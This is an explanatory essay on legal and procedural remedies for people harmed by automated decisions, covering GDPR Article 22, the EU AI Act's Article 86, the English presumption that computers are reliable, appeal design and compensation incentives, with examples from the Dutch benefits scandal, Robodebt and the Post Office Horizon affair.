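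Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them significantly. An organisation can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards.

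The main limit of Article 22 is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The Dutch tax agency, for example, could argue that it didn't apply because officials made the final decisions. The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score already counts as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Legislation may be moving the other way. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, which would make automated decisions easier to justify, and the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version with looser rules.

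Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a person the right to have the organisation that used a high-risk AI system explain what role the system played in a decision and what the main elements of that decision were. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the EU has postponed the main rules on those to December 2027. It's therefore doubtful whether anyone can rely on the article before then.

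An explanation would have helped Dutch parents, who often didn't know what the agency suspected them of, but it doesn't cancel a debt or repay anyone. The article also probably wouldn't cover the other two scandals, because the Act's definition of AI generally leaves out programs that only follow rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging was simple arithmetic, and Horizon was accounting software. A law about harmful automated decisions should apply regardless of how sophisticated the software is.

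English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. A 1984 law required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999 because critics considered it impractical. The Post Office began installing Horizon, its accounting software, in branches that same year. A subpostmaster could then challenge the accounts only with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, held the error logs. The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on reform between January and April 2025, when the presumption still applied.

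If the legal presumption that computers work correctly were abolished completely, a prosecutor might have to prove that the clock in every mobile phone was right. A court could instead keep the presumption for simple devices, and require an organisation that relies on a complex system to disclose the system's known faults before using its records against anyone.

### An appeal procedure that reaches people who don't appeal

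All these legal tools rely on the person harmed to act, and most people don't. Suppose an agency's software makes 10,000 decisions, 200 of them wrong, and one in ten of the people wronged appeals. Even if all 20 appeals succeed, 180 errors remain. A manager who estimated the error rate from successful appeals would get 0.2%, when the true rate is 2%.

A working procedure starts by suspending the decision while the appeal is open. If the agency waits three months to collect a $2,000 debt, it loses about $20 in interest at 4% a year. If it collects at once and the debt is false, the person may lose her home. Some people will appeal only to gain time, but the agency loses little money this way on most debts. Some decisions are dangerous to suspend, such as taking a driving licence from someone with failing eyesight. The agency should decide those appeals within days.

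The agency then needs a reviewer who has the authority to cancel the decision and order a refund, and who can check it against evidence that doesn't come from the system. If the system averaged the person's income, this evidence means payslips or bank records, and the agency should ask the employer for payslips the person no longer has. If nobody can find independent evidence of the debt, the agency should drop it.

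Deadlines help only if the agency has enough staff to meet them. Dutch courts set 17,937 deadlines for decisions by the repair organisation, and it missed 14,083 of them.

After each successful appeal, the agency should look for other people affected by the same error. Suppose one faulty rule caused 150 of 200 errors and the other 50 have nothing in common. In each group, one wronged person in ten appeals.

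| Cause | Errors | Corrected on appeal | Found by searching | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty rule | 150 | 15 | 135 | 0 |
| Unrelated mistakes | 50 | 5 | 0 | 45 |
| Total | 200 | 20 | 135 | 45 |

The search reduces uncorrected errors from 180 to 45. It works only if the agency has recorded which rules and data produced each decision. The agency should also check a random sample, in case nobody affected by a faulty rule appeals. A sample of 300 decisions would contain six errors on average, and the chance of it containing none is below 1%.

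The search should extend to older programs. Britain opened a separate scheme in October 2025 for subpostmasters who had shortfalls with Capture, another Post Office accounting program, and by July 31, 2026, it had paid them over £8.5 million, according to *Post Office Capture financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026).

Once the agency has found people, it should pay them without waiting for a claim. The main Horizon scheme had received only 2,417 eligible claims by March 2021 and has received 12,192 since. If it had refused late claims, five out of six claimants would have got nothing. In Australia, the new Robodebt settlement required people to register, unlike the first. SBS reports that about 125,000 did, compared with the 433,000 who had received unlawful debts. Some of the others may have moved, died or wanted nothing more to do with the agency.

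The agency also has to make sure that people can keep their compensation. Australia is exempting Robodebt compensation from debt recovery and income tests, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. The Netherlands can't do the same for the roughly 1,700 parents and relatives it supports abroad, some of whom may lose local benefits because their compensation counts as wealth.

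### Whether compensation licenses harm

An organisation that can pay for harm afterwards may come to treat it as a running cost. Suppose the software in the example saves the agency $50 per decision, a total of $500,000, and each error does $5,000 of damage. The 200 errors do $1 million of damage, which is more than the software saves. But if the agency compensates only the 20 people who appeal, it pays $100,000 and comes out $400,000 ahead. It then has no financial reason to fix the software, and it has a reason not to look for the other 180 people, because it might have to compensate them too.

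If the agency has to find and compensate everyone harmed, it loses $500,000 and would do better to switch the software off. Compensation is therefore most likely to let an agency keep harming people when few of those harmed receive it.

Having to pay may still not deter a government, because the officials responsible don't pay the money themselves. In June 2026 the highest Dutch administrative court concluded that penalty payments no longer gave the repair organisation an effective incentive to decide on time. No payment is enough when a decision contributes to a suicide or separates a child from her parents. For decisions that could have such effects, the law should require independent evidence before anyone acts, even if compensation is available later.

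The stricter response of refusing automated decisions altogether could harm more people, because clerks make mistakes too. If clerks got 4% of the 10,000 decisions wrong, refusing the software would double the number of people harmed, from 200 to 400. Those errors might also be harder to find. A faulty rule leaves the same trace in every case, so an agency can search for it, whereas a clerk's mistakes may have nothing in common. But a faulty automated system can harm far more people than a single clerk could, as when false debts were raised against 433,000 people.

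The philosopher Christine Susienka would keep some decisions for humans even if a machine made fewer mistakes. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, she argues that people facing a life sentence or the refusal of life-saving treatment deserve a decision from a person who understands what it means for them. She therefore supports a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and wants the public to debate which ones.

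This is a good reason to keep judges, but the Dutch scandal shows that a human decision may provide little protection. The officials could have borne moral responsibility for their decisions only if they had known why a family was under suspicion and had been free to decide in its favour.
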